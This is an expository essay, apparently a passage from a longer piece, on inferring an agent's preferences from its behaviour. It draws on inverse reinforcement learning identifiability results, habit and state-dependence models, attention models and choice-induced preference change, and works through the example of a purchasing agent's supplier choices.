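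A sensible explanation, such as "he wants to arrive on time but misjudges how long the walk takes", is probably much longer when spelled out for every situation. It has to give the exact size of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a shopper would have to include that difference. Writing it would also mean settling questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Each such decision adds information that the policy does not contain.

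Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the greedy explanation takes 1,000,100, and the sensible explanation takes 1,010,000. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the greedy explanation starts out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Both predict the same behaviour, so no observation changes the ratio.

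Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. They base this partly on the fact that philosophers and economists have not found a short formula that turns behaviour into preferences, which is weak evidence. But another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward R fit the policy, then so do the reward −R and a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. The two descriptions differ by a pair of minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that wants decent conditions for farm workers and pursues them fairly well from one that wants terrible conditions and just as regularly fails to get them.

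The argument depends on how one measures complexity. A program's length varies with the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, add only a few bits. This leaves a gap in the argument, because researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The gap is little help in avoiding the argument's conclusion, however, because anyone who built human psychology into the language would be supplying the answer themselves.

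Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy explanation can be almost as fast if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, still allows at least one of the three explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a combination that uses the indifferent explanation for half of the situations and the greedy one for the rest.

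### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that she cannot deduce from observations. The calculation of the utility gap between the suppliers relied on one, that the temperature is positive. At temperature −1, the agent would choose worse options more often, so the same 18 orders in 20 would imply a gap of −2.20 instead of 2.20, and the agent would prefer B. Researchers assume that the temperature is positive, but no number of coffee orders could confirm it.

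Bayesian inference does not avoid the problem. To compute how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to average over the possible planners, which requires a prior probability for each one.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) goes further and argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. He was answering a commenter, Veedrac, who had objected that the proof concerns abstract pairs of planners and rewards. Veedrac argued that it does not show that simplicity fails to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with reversed competence. Armstrong replies that the first description only seems simpler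 to us because evolution gave us machinery for modelling other humans, the same machinery that leads people to see gods behind the weather. For an observer without that machinery, the first description would be the more complex one.

Veedrac's objection has some merit, because a person is more than a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's own poker example shows why this matters. Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable but would explain his confident play. She calls rather than folding, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want money, in which case she must be judging by the cards and expecting to win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, in which case she must be judging by his confidence and expecting to lose.

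An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell the two versions apart. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer would still have to assume that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is an estimate of her chance of winning.

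The theorems therefore show that behaviour does not determine preferences. Armstrong makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about preferences to determine. Hausman, who takes preferences to be evaluations in the agent's mind, could accept all the theorems. Shared instincts explain why the office manager and her colleagues usually agree about what a human employee wants. Those instincts are a poorer guide if the purchasing agent is a program, since it may make different mistakes from a person.

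### Modelling particular mistakes

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers have tried to improve on the assumption of noisy rationality by adding detail to the choice model by hand, and others have tried to learn the model from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) took the first approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelling agents that may hold false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the worth of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. After the 30 days, it changes its mind. A *Naive* agent doesn't foresee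 this change, while a *Sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

In the main example, an agent walks through a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. A Naive agent that prefers the café on the whole takes the shortest route towards it, which passes a donut shop, and goes into the donut shop instead. A Sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The program starts from uniform priors and computes the posterior probability of each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and agent type.

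Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by the same agent, who ended up at a donut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the long walk as noise.

They then compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

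- 120 people had already seen the agent choose the café twice. They rated explanations of a walk that ended at the donut shop or of the detour to the café, and gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation and avoiding it.
- 31 people explained the donut walk in their own words and 40 explained the detour, without having seen any earlier walks. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation below both.
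- 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent of them inferred a preference for the café.

The last figure has a reported margin of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. It still suggests that people do not simply count choices, since the agent chose donuts twice as often. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority.

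The program gives definite answers because it covers only a limited set of agents. Its noise setting runs from random choice to perfect choice, so no agent in the set systematically picks the worst option. It also assigns utility to restaurants and not to arbitrary movements, which excludes the greedy explanation.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses an example to show how much ambiguity remains without such limits. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). At either of the first two steps, he can go home instead for a reward of 0. He divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once he has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home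 is better.

A *resolute* agent, which sticks to its first plan, buys the membership and exercises. A Naive agent buys it but then goes home without exercising. A Sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise either, so it goes home without buying. All three have the same reward function, but the Sophisticated agent behaves just like someone who has no interest in fitness.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem persists even if the observer knows the agent's type, temperature, discount function and whole policy. In nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, some other reward function fits the same behaviour but would lead to different behaviour from the true one if the discount function changed, provided the new discount function discounts the next step differently. So the observer can't work out from behaviour alone what the gym-goer would do if he were more patient,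 which may be what she means by asking what he really values.

A bias can also make inference easier if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with a larger reward on one side and a smaller one on the other. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal its preference.

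### Learning the planner from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumes that she discounts hyperbolically might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. A program trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

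Shah and colleagues tried not to choose a bias in advance. They simulated agents moving around a grid with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes slipped sideways. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some looked only a few steps ahead. In place of a fixed planner, the researchers used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and train the network to match the agent's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's output matched that behaviour.

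Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, which excludes planners that behave arbitrarily on each map. However many maps are used for training, this leaves the sign of the reward undetermined, because an agent that maximises a reward R on every map also minimises −R on every map. They therefore needed a further assumption and tried two, either that the agent was close to optimal or that the researchers knew what it wanted in some of the tasks and could learn its planner from those.

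A learned planner could give better estimates of the rewards than a wrong assumption about the agent's bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve with better networks, but recommended that, for the foreseeable future, researchers combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

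The office manager could try the version with known rewards by telling the purchasing agent to buy the cheapest paper, seeing how well it does, and using what she learns about its planner to interpret the coffee orders. She would have to assume that the agent wants to follow the instruction and that it shops for paper the same way it shops for coffee. Shah and colleagues doubt that people have the same biases in different kinds of tasks.

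### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

No choice rule describes a real agent exactly, so it matters how much an error in the rule distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors can lead to very large mistakes about the reward. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which errors are harmless.

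Suppose an agent with reward R* follows rule g, so its behaviour is g(R*), but the observer assumes it follows rule f. She then infers some reward R_H for which f(R_H) is the same behaviour. She can still use R_H if it always has the same best policies as R*. A stricter test requires R_H to rank all policies in the same order as R*.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature can still meet the stricter test. If she assumes a temperature of 1 when the purchasing agent's is 2, she halves the utility gap but still ranks the suppliers correctly. She can be wrong about more than the temperature if she needs only the best policy. Suppose she uses a Boltzmann model that values future situations as if the agent will always choose the best action from then on. She will still find the best policy if the agent's actual rule gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. But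 a model in which the agent always takes a best action allows for no error in the rule.

A wrong discount factor fails both tests, and the two-room agent shows why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the true one is 0.9. As before, she can pick any state values v and construct a reward that fits the behaviour under her assumption:

ln π(a|s) + v(current room) − 0.89 × v(next room).

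With the correct factor she would have subtracted 0.9 × v(next room), which would have been harmless potential shaping. Her estimate therefore contains an unintended bonus of 0.01 × v(next room) at every step. The behaviour does not limit v. If v is 0 in room 1 and 500 in room 2, every step that ends in room 2 earns a bonus of 5 points. An agent that planned with this reward and the true discount factor would leave room 1 about 98.6 per cent of the time, whereas the real agent leaves it 10 per cent of the time. If v is −500 in room 2, the bonus becomes a penalty and the estimate errs in the other direction.

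Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount factor or the environment's dynamics cannot guarantee that the estimated reward is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one.

This is a worst case. An observer who set v to 0 in both rooms would get the logarithm of the policy whatever discount factor she assumed, so assuming the wrong one would do no harm. But the behaviour gives her no more reason to choose 0 than 500. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong choice rules led to large errors but better rules reduced them. A more accurate model of the agent is therefore still useful, even without a guarantee.

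Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. An agent that orders from A 50.1 per cent of the time and one that does so 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for every choice rule in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, so it applies to agents that hardly care what happens. The problem is much less serious for the purchasing agent, whose 18 orders in 20 are far from an even split.

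## How habit, convenience and repeated attention can look like a preference

If habit, convenience or attention produced part of the purchasing agent's record, a Boltzmann model that gives each supplier a fixed utility will include their effect in the 2.20 utility gap in favour of supplier A. Psychologists and economists have models of these processes that are precise enough to show how this happens and how the resulting choices differ from those of an agent with a lasting preference.

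### Actions that grow stronger with repetition

An agent that plans can switch to B the day it learns that A has lost its certificate. An agent that instead acts on a number stored for each action in each situation needs less computation, but those numbers change only with further experience, so it may keep ordering from A for some time.

Researchers disagree about what the stored numbers record. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the view that they are estimates of long-run value learned from past rewards and punishments. Computer scientists call this learning *model-free* because the agent needs no model of what its actions lead to. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit records only which actions the agent has recently taken. Both ideas go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect states that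 rewarding outcomes make an action more likely, and his less famous law of exercise states that people tend to repeat actions regardless of reward (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*).

In the repetition model, every choice updates the strength H of each action a available in situation s:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α × (c − H(s,a)).

Here c is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule has no reward term. The agent also has a planner, and it chooses actions using a weighted combination of habit strengths and the values the planner computes.

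Suppose the purchasing agent values a certified order at 1 and any other order at 0. Its learning rate is 0.1, habit and planning have a weight of one half each, and it applies the Boltzmann rule to the combination at a temperature of 0.2. It orders from A 20 times in a row, after which B takes over the certificate:

| Moment | Habit strength of A | Habit strength of B | Worth of A now | Worth of B now | Chance of ordering from A |
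|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| After 20 orders from A | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Certificate moves to B | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| After 5 orders from B | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

This agent cares about certificates equally throughout. But after the first 20 orders, an observer who knew the temperature and nothing about habits would estimate a utility gap of 0.94 in favour of A, although the planned values contribute only 0.5 of it. Just after the certificate moves, she would conclude that the agent was almost indifferent. Without the 20 repetitions, the agent would have ordered from A only 8 per cent of the time at that point.

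In the full model the weights also change with experience. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulated agent that received a reward half the time for action A and never for action B, until the reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The planner soon learned that B was better, but the habit system favoured A long after the swap and changed only once the agent was choosing B regularly.

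The habit system learns from every action, including those the planner selected, so an agent that keeps choosing something because it values it will also form a habit of choosing it. A habit can therefore be evidence of what the agent used to value, but it is much weaker evidence if the agent began by following an instruction or accepting a default.

Experiments on mice and people support the idea that repetition has an effect of its own. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. They measured dopamine, a chemical brain cells use for signalling, in a region called the tail of the striatum. Dopamine release there followed the animals' movements and resembled the bracketed term in the update rule, the difference between the action taken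 and the action predicted. It shrank as the mice learned to respond predictably to each sound, and grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly affect it. Artificially stimulating this dopamine signal biased the mice towards repeating their earlier actions.

People usually choose the better option more often, so repetition is hard to separate from value. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, designed a task that varies the two independently. Participants learned how many points each of eight shapes was worth. Two of the shapes were worth 5 points each. One appeared mostly beside a 3-point shape, so participants usually chose it. The other appeared mostly beside a 7-point shape, so they usually passed it over. There were similar pairs worth 3 and 7 points. After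 five days of training, with 160 choices a day, participants saw the equally valuable shapes side by side for the first time.

How often participants had made each choice earlier influenced what they did in the test, even though an agent that cared only about points would have been indifferent. Nebe and colleagues also ran a task without rewards, in which a coloured frame told people which picture to select, and concluded that habits may arise without external reinforcement. However, the laboratory measures of habit they compared did not agree with one another, and none was associated with the habits that participants reported in everyday life.

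A habit of this kind shows when the agent's next choice depends on its recent choices even though its options are unchanged, and when the agent is slow to respond to a change in an outcome's value. Miller and colleagues' model reproduces the finding that trained animals keep working for food they no longer want. Hurrying the agent may help expose a habit, since Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people can't override habitual responses when they have less than about 600 milliseconds to respond. But a hurried agent also reads less of the list, so time pressure alone doesn't distinguish the effects of habit from those of attention.

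### Lasting taste or dependence on the last choice

Economists call it *state dependence* when a past choice itself changes the probability of the next one. In 1981 James Heckman distinguished this from spurious state dependence, in which people repeat a choice only because their tastes differ from other people's and stay the same.

Suppose an economist finds that 82 per cent of shoppers who bought coffee brand A last time buy it again, and that the figure for brand B is the same. This would happen if half the shoppers buy A nine times in ten and the other half buy B nine times in ten, regardless of what they bought last, because the repeat rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It would also happen if all the shoppers were alike and each repeated their last purchase 82 per cent of the time.

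The two populations differ in what shoppers who bought A and then B will buy next. If tastes are lasting, half of these shoppers prefer A and made an exception when they bought B, while the other half prefer B and have returned to it, so half will buy A next. If everyone tends to repeat their last purchase, only 18 per cent will buy A next.

This approach works even when the economist doesn't know how tastes vary. If a shopper always buys A with the same probability p, the sequences AABB and ABAB are equally likely, because each has probability p²(1 − p)² whatever p is. If she repeats her last purchase 82 per cent of the time, AABB is about 21 times as likely as ABAB. The purchasing agent's two orders from B could occupy 190 pairs of positions among the 20, and 19 of those pairs are adjacent. With a fixed taste, the two orders would be adjacent 10 per cent of the time, so adjacent orders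 would be mild evidence of dependence.

*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 households in 2019. In its model, household i's utility from product q is

A_iq + γ_q × (1 if the household bought q last time, otherwise 0) + β × price + a random shock.

A_iq is the household's lasting taste for the product, γ_q is the effect of having just bought it, and β is the effect of price. The records contain about six purchases per household, too few to estimate each household's tastes accurately, so the paper estimates γ and β from conditions that hold whatever those tastes are.

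A common alternative is to assume that tastes across households follow a particular distribution. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) warns that these estimates are not robust if the assumed distribution is wrong. For example, a model that allows too little variation in taste will attribute some repeat purchases to the last purchase when they actually reflect taste. Leaving tastes unrestricted avoids this, but earlier methods required taste to enter the model as a simple added term. That is a problem when shoppers plan ahead, because their tastes then also affect how much they value future situations.

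Ignoring state dependence creates the opposite error. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) points out that habit tends to look like low sensitivity to price in models without it. If the purchasing agent stays with A when B offers a discount, someone using such a model will conclude that the agent doesn't care much about money.

Repeated choices can also cluster for reasons unrelated to the last choice. B may have run a two-week sale, which would put both orders from B side by side. Or the agent may have a cupboard full of A's coffee and no need to order. Economists call the second case *duration dependence*, because the time since the last purchase matters.

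Temporary discounts can help with the first problem if the observer has a record of prices. An agent with a fixed taste for A that switched to B for a sale should return to A as soon as the sale ends, while one with state dependence should stay with B longer. In a 2010 study of margarine and orange juice purchases, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi found that inertia remained after they allowed for very varied tastes and for influences that persist from one purchase to the next. They judged that it came from a form of loyalty rather than from the effort of searching or from learning about the products.

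### Clicks, defaults and switching costs

An agent can show state dependence without having a habit. The purchasing agent might reorder from A because the website has saved A's order form and switching to a new supplier would take more work. It would then be weighing that extra work against the benefit of switching, which an agent acting from habit doesn't do.

Effort can also favour A from the first order, independently of past choices. Suppose an order takes 3 clicks with A and 8 with B. At temperature 1, a penalty of 0.44 per click would explain the whole gap of 2.20. An observer who left clicks out of her model can discover the mistake by shortening B's order form. If effort explains everything, the share of orders going to A should fall from 90 to 71 per cent when B needs 5 clicks, and to 50 per cent when B needs 3. If the agent cares only about certificates, the share should stay at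 90 per cent.

Defaults can have large effects even when people face serious costs. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Handel studied a large firm that changed the health insurance it offered. Employees who had joined the firm a year before premiums rose already had a plan, and for many of them the default was to keep comprehensive insurance. Employees who joined in the year of the rise had no existing plan and had to choose one. Each group had about 1,500 people, with almost identical demographics. Handel describes the evidence for general readers in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014).

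The new arrivals were much less likely to take comprehensive insurance at the higher price. Since the two groups probably had similar tastes and health risks, the difference is good evidence that many of the earlier arrivals kept their plan because they already had it. Handel then fitted a model of health risk, risk aversion and inertia, and estimated that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not switching to the best plan for them. Unlike the comparison between the two groups, that figure depends on how the model determines which plan was best.

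An observer who left inertia out of the model might conclude that people who paid so much to keep comprehensive insurance were extremely averse to risk. She would then expect them to buy generous insurance for their cars and houses too. She could check this by looking at new employees, who must make an active choice. The office manager could run a similar check by deleting the saved order form and asking the purchasing agent to choose a supplier afresh.

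It is less clear what the $2,032 measures. Handel's 2011 working paper, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, called the same phenomenon a switching cost, a term that suggests employees found the paperwork or the upheaval worse than losing the money. But some employees may never have compared the plans, in which case their choices would not show how much they disliked switching.

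### Options the agent never considers

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti gave a simple model of overlooked options in 2014. An agent notices each option a with some probability g(a), independently of the others, and picks the best of the options it has noticed. The set of noticed options is its *consideration set*. The agent chooses a only if it notices a and fails to notice anything better, so

P(a) = g(a) × the product of (1 − g(b)) over every option b that it prefers to a.

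If it notices nothing, it takes a default, such as placing no order.

Suppose the purchasing agent prefers B but, because A is at the top of the list, always notices A and notices B only 10 per cent of the time. It will then order from A with probability 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9. Under the Boltzmann model, this implies a utility gap of 2.20 in favour of A, which has the wrong sign. An agent that prefers A, notices it 90 per cent of the time and always notices B would also order from A with probability 0.9.

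Removing one supplier from the list would distinguish these agents:

| Agent | Orders with both listed | Orders with only A listed | Orders with only B listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B, seldom notices it | A 90%, B 10% | A 100% | B 10%, none 90% |
| Prefers A, usually notices it | A 90%, B 10% | A 90%, none 10% | B 100% |

Removing an option from the menu increases how often the agent picks options it ranks lower and doesn't change how often it picks options it ranks higher. Manzini and Mariotti proved that an observer who sees choices from enough different menus can recover both the agent's ranking and its probability of noticing each option. Their proof assumes that the chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. This assumption would fail if B were the only coffee listed and the purchasing agent, needing coffee, searched until it saw B. The observer could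 instead move B to the top of the list or send the agent a message about it, and see whether the agent picks B more often.

### Looking longer at an option

Attention also affects choices between options the agent has certainly noticed. In a 2010 study, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel tracked people's eyes as they chose snacks. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes the experiment. Participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated the two equally.

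Krajbich and colleagues explained this with the *attentional drift-diffusion model*. At each moment the agent has a running score R, which moves up as evidence favours the left option and down as it favours the right one. The agent chooses when R reaches an upper or a lower barrier. *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* gives the equations. While the agent looks left,

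R(now) = R(before) + d × (V_left − θ × V_right) + noise,

and while it looks right,

R(now) = R(before) − d × (V_right − θ × V_left) + noise.

V_left and V_right are the ratings, d sets the speed, and θ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives to the option it isn't looking at. Where the agent looks makes no difference if θ is 1, and it ignores the other option entirely if θ is 0.

Suppose a participant rates both snacks 5, θ is 0.3, and she spends 60 per cent of the time looking left. The score rises at an average rate of 3.5d while she looks left and falls at 3.5d while she looks right, so its overall average rate of increase is 0.6 × 3.5d − 0.4 × 3.5d = 0.7d. If she had divided her time equally, the left snack would have needed a rating about 1.1 points higher than the right one's to produce the same drift. An observer who sees only her choices will therefore infer that she prefers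 the left snack, even though she likes both equally. Anything that regularly draws her gaze to the left, such as a brighter wrapper, will make this apparent preference persist.

People may also look longer at a snack because they already prefer it. But *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites evidence that gaze directly causes some of the bias. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated attention and found that this shifted choices as the model predicts. Their tasks involved judgements about what people saw, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how strongly it affects preferences.

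The model also predicts that the effect of looking reverses when both snacks have a rating of −5, so that looking longer at one makes the participant less likely to choose it. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* reports that people choose aversive items less often when they look at them for longer. This reversal helps to separate attention from liking, because a general tendency to take whatever one looks at, or to look at whatever one is about to take, would not produce it.

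Repeated attention may change the liking itself. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more after meeting it repeatedly, even if they never choose it. If the purchasing agent is a person, it may grow fond of A's name after seeing it at the top of the list on every visit. Moving B to the top would then have less effect than it would on an agent that reads only the first line, and the observer might mistake this fondness for habit. She could check by showing the agent both names equally often for a while without letting it place orders. Its liking for B should rise towards its liking for A through exposure, whereas a habit of ordering from B can't form without orders.

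### When choosing creates the preference

Choosing something may also make the agent like it more. If so, an estimate based on later choices could correctly describe what the agent prefers now, even though it had no such preference at the start.

Psychologists have used the *free-choice paradigm* since the 1950s to study whether choosing something changes how much people like it. People rate a set of items, such as music albums, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen album's rating rises and the rejected album's rating falls. Psychologists call the change in the gap between the two ratings the *spreading of alternatives*. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the idea that rejecting something attractive is uncomfortable, so people adjust their opinions to fit their choice.

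In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains Chen and Risen's argument, which assumes only that ratings are unbiased but imperfect and that people's choices partly reflect what they like.

Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.5 for album A and 7.5 for album B, but she happens to rate both at 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take B, because she likes it more. Her next ratings will on average be 6.5 and 7.5, so the chosen album gains half a point and the rejected one loses half a point. This spread of 1 point appears even though her liking for both has stayed the same, because the experimenter sorted the albums by her choice, which reflected a difference that the first ratings missed.

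Izuma and Murayama simulated this process 10,000 times with fixed preferences. The simulated participants showed a clear spread after difficult choices between equally rated items and almost none after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because an easy choice causes little discomfort. Researchers had long compared difficult with easy choices to show that dissonance was responsible, but this comparison cannot rule out the artefact because fixed preferences produce the same pattern.

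Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski replied that Chen and Risen had assumed that choices reveal preferences perfectly. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that they showed the artefact matters less as choices become more random. In the album example, a woman who picks B only 80 per cent of the time has an expected spread of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and one who picks at random has an expected spread of 0. But any choice that partly reflects liking still produces some of the artefact.

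Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. Any spread between those two ratings can't be an effect of the choice, which comes later. They found a spread in this group, confirming that the artefact occurs in practice. In their first study, they found no further effect of choosing before the second rating. When they made the choice more important to participants, they found a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Izuma and colleagues later used the same control and found a larger spread when people chose between the ratings, along with a matching change in activity in a brain area related to reward.

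Another solution is to offer a choice that can't reflect existing preferences. Sharot and colleagues told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would flash on a screen for 2 milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense strings. Participants' ratings of the destination they believed they had chosen still rose afterwards, but there was no such change when a computer made the choice.

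Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the artefact properly and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier analysis of 18 studies, most of which could not exclude the artefact, had given 0.61. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by less than half as much as psychologists had believed. However, there were only four studies, and two of them reached significance only with a one-tailed test, which is more lenient. There is also little good evidence that the change lasts. One study retested people after three years, but it compared choices made under very different conditions and did not report a significant difference from its control group at that point.

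These experiments involve a single choice between two items. The purchasing agent has chosen A 18 times, but later choices may add less than the first, so the total effect may be less than 18 times as large. Still, an agent that began with A because it was at the top of the list could come to like A's coffee. If it then searched for A on an unfamiliar website and filled in a longer form to get it, its preference would count as a value. But it would value A's coffee itself, so the office manager would still have no reason to expect it to buy a certified chair.

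## Why a change of domain can separate a value from a habit, and when it cannot

If the purchasing agent cares about labour standards, it should also look for certified sellers when it buys other things. The office manager can check this by moving the agent to a new domain, but certified purchases there will support the value explanation only if the rival explanations predict something else. More exactly, by Bayes' rule, the value explanation becomes more probable when it gives the new choices a higher probability than the rivals do on average, with each rival weighted by its prior.

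A *domain-change test* checks whether a preference found in one domain predicts choices in another domain where the rival explanations predict something different. Moving the agent to a furniture website would not meet that condition if the certified seller were again first in the list and took the fewest clicks. Value, convenience and attention would all predict the same orders, so the manager would learn nothing about which was right.

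### Five orders for work clothes

The manager now asks the agent to buy work clothes on a website with two sellers. The certified seller is last in the list and needs more clicks, and the agent has never ordered from it. Before looking at any orders, the manager writes down how often she would expect the agent to choose the certified seller under each explanation. She gives the value explanation 0.8, since the extra clicks might sometimes put the agent off. A habit of ordering coffee from A has no cue here, so she gives it 0.5. Convenience and attention would both usually lead the agent to the other seller, so she gives each of them 0.2.

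The agent places five orders, and four go to the certified seller. Under the value explanation, the likelihood of that sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.082. With equal priors of one quarter, the results are:

| Explanation | Chance of a certified order | Likelihood of the five orders | Posterior | Posterior if the habit follows a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | 0.0819 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Habit | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
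| Convenience | 0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the case where the cue for the habit was a green leaf that marks certified sellers on both websites, rather than supplier A. An agent that clicks on green leaves from habit would also choose the certified seller with probability 0.8. The likelihood of the habit explanation then rises to 0.0819, and the test can't distinguish the habit from a value.

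Even without the shared label, the test is much better at ruling out convenience than habit. Each certified order multiplies the odds of value over convenience by 4, and the one uncertified order divides them by 4, which leaves them at 64 to 1. The odds of value over habit reach only 2.6 to 1, because an agent acting from habit would split its orders evenly without its cue, while one acting for convenience would usually choose the uncertified option. If the agent does value certificates, the manager would need about 16 orders on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against habit. If the habit is to choose whatever carries the green leaf, no number of orders with that label on the certified option would help, because habit and value would lead to the same choices.

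The posterior also depends on the priors. With the manager's earlier priors of 0.4 for value, 0.3 for convenience, 0.2 for attention and 0.1 for habit, the posterior for value is 0.90 without the shared label and 0.79 with it. With the label, however, the odds of value over habit are still 4 to 1, as they were before the test.

The calculation also treats the five orders as independent. An agent that picked the certified seller by chance the first time might return to it because the website had saved the order form, or because a new habit had begun to form. After a single certified order, the posterior probability of a value is only 0.47. The manager could avoid this problem by using five new domains and counting only the first order in each. She also needs to write down her predictions in advance. Otherwise, she could explain any result by deciding afterwards how far the habit should have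 spread.

### Why a value should reach a new domain

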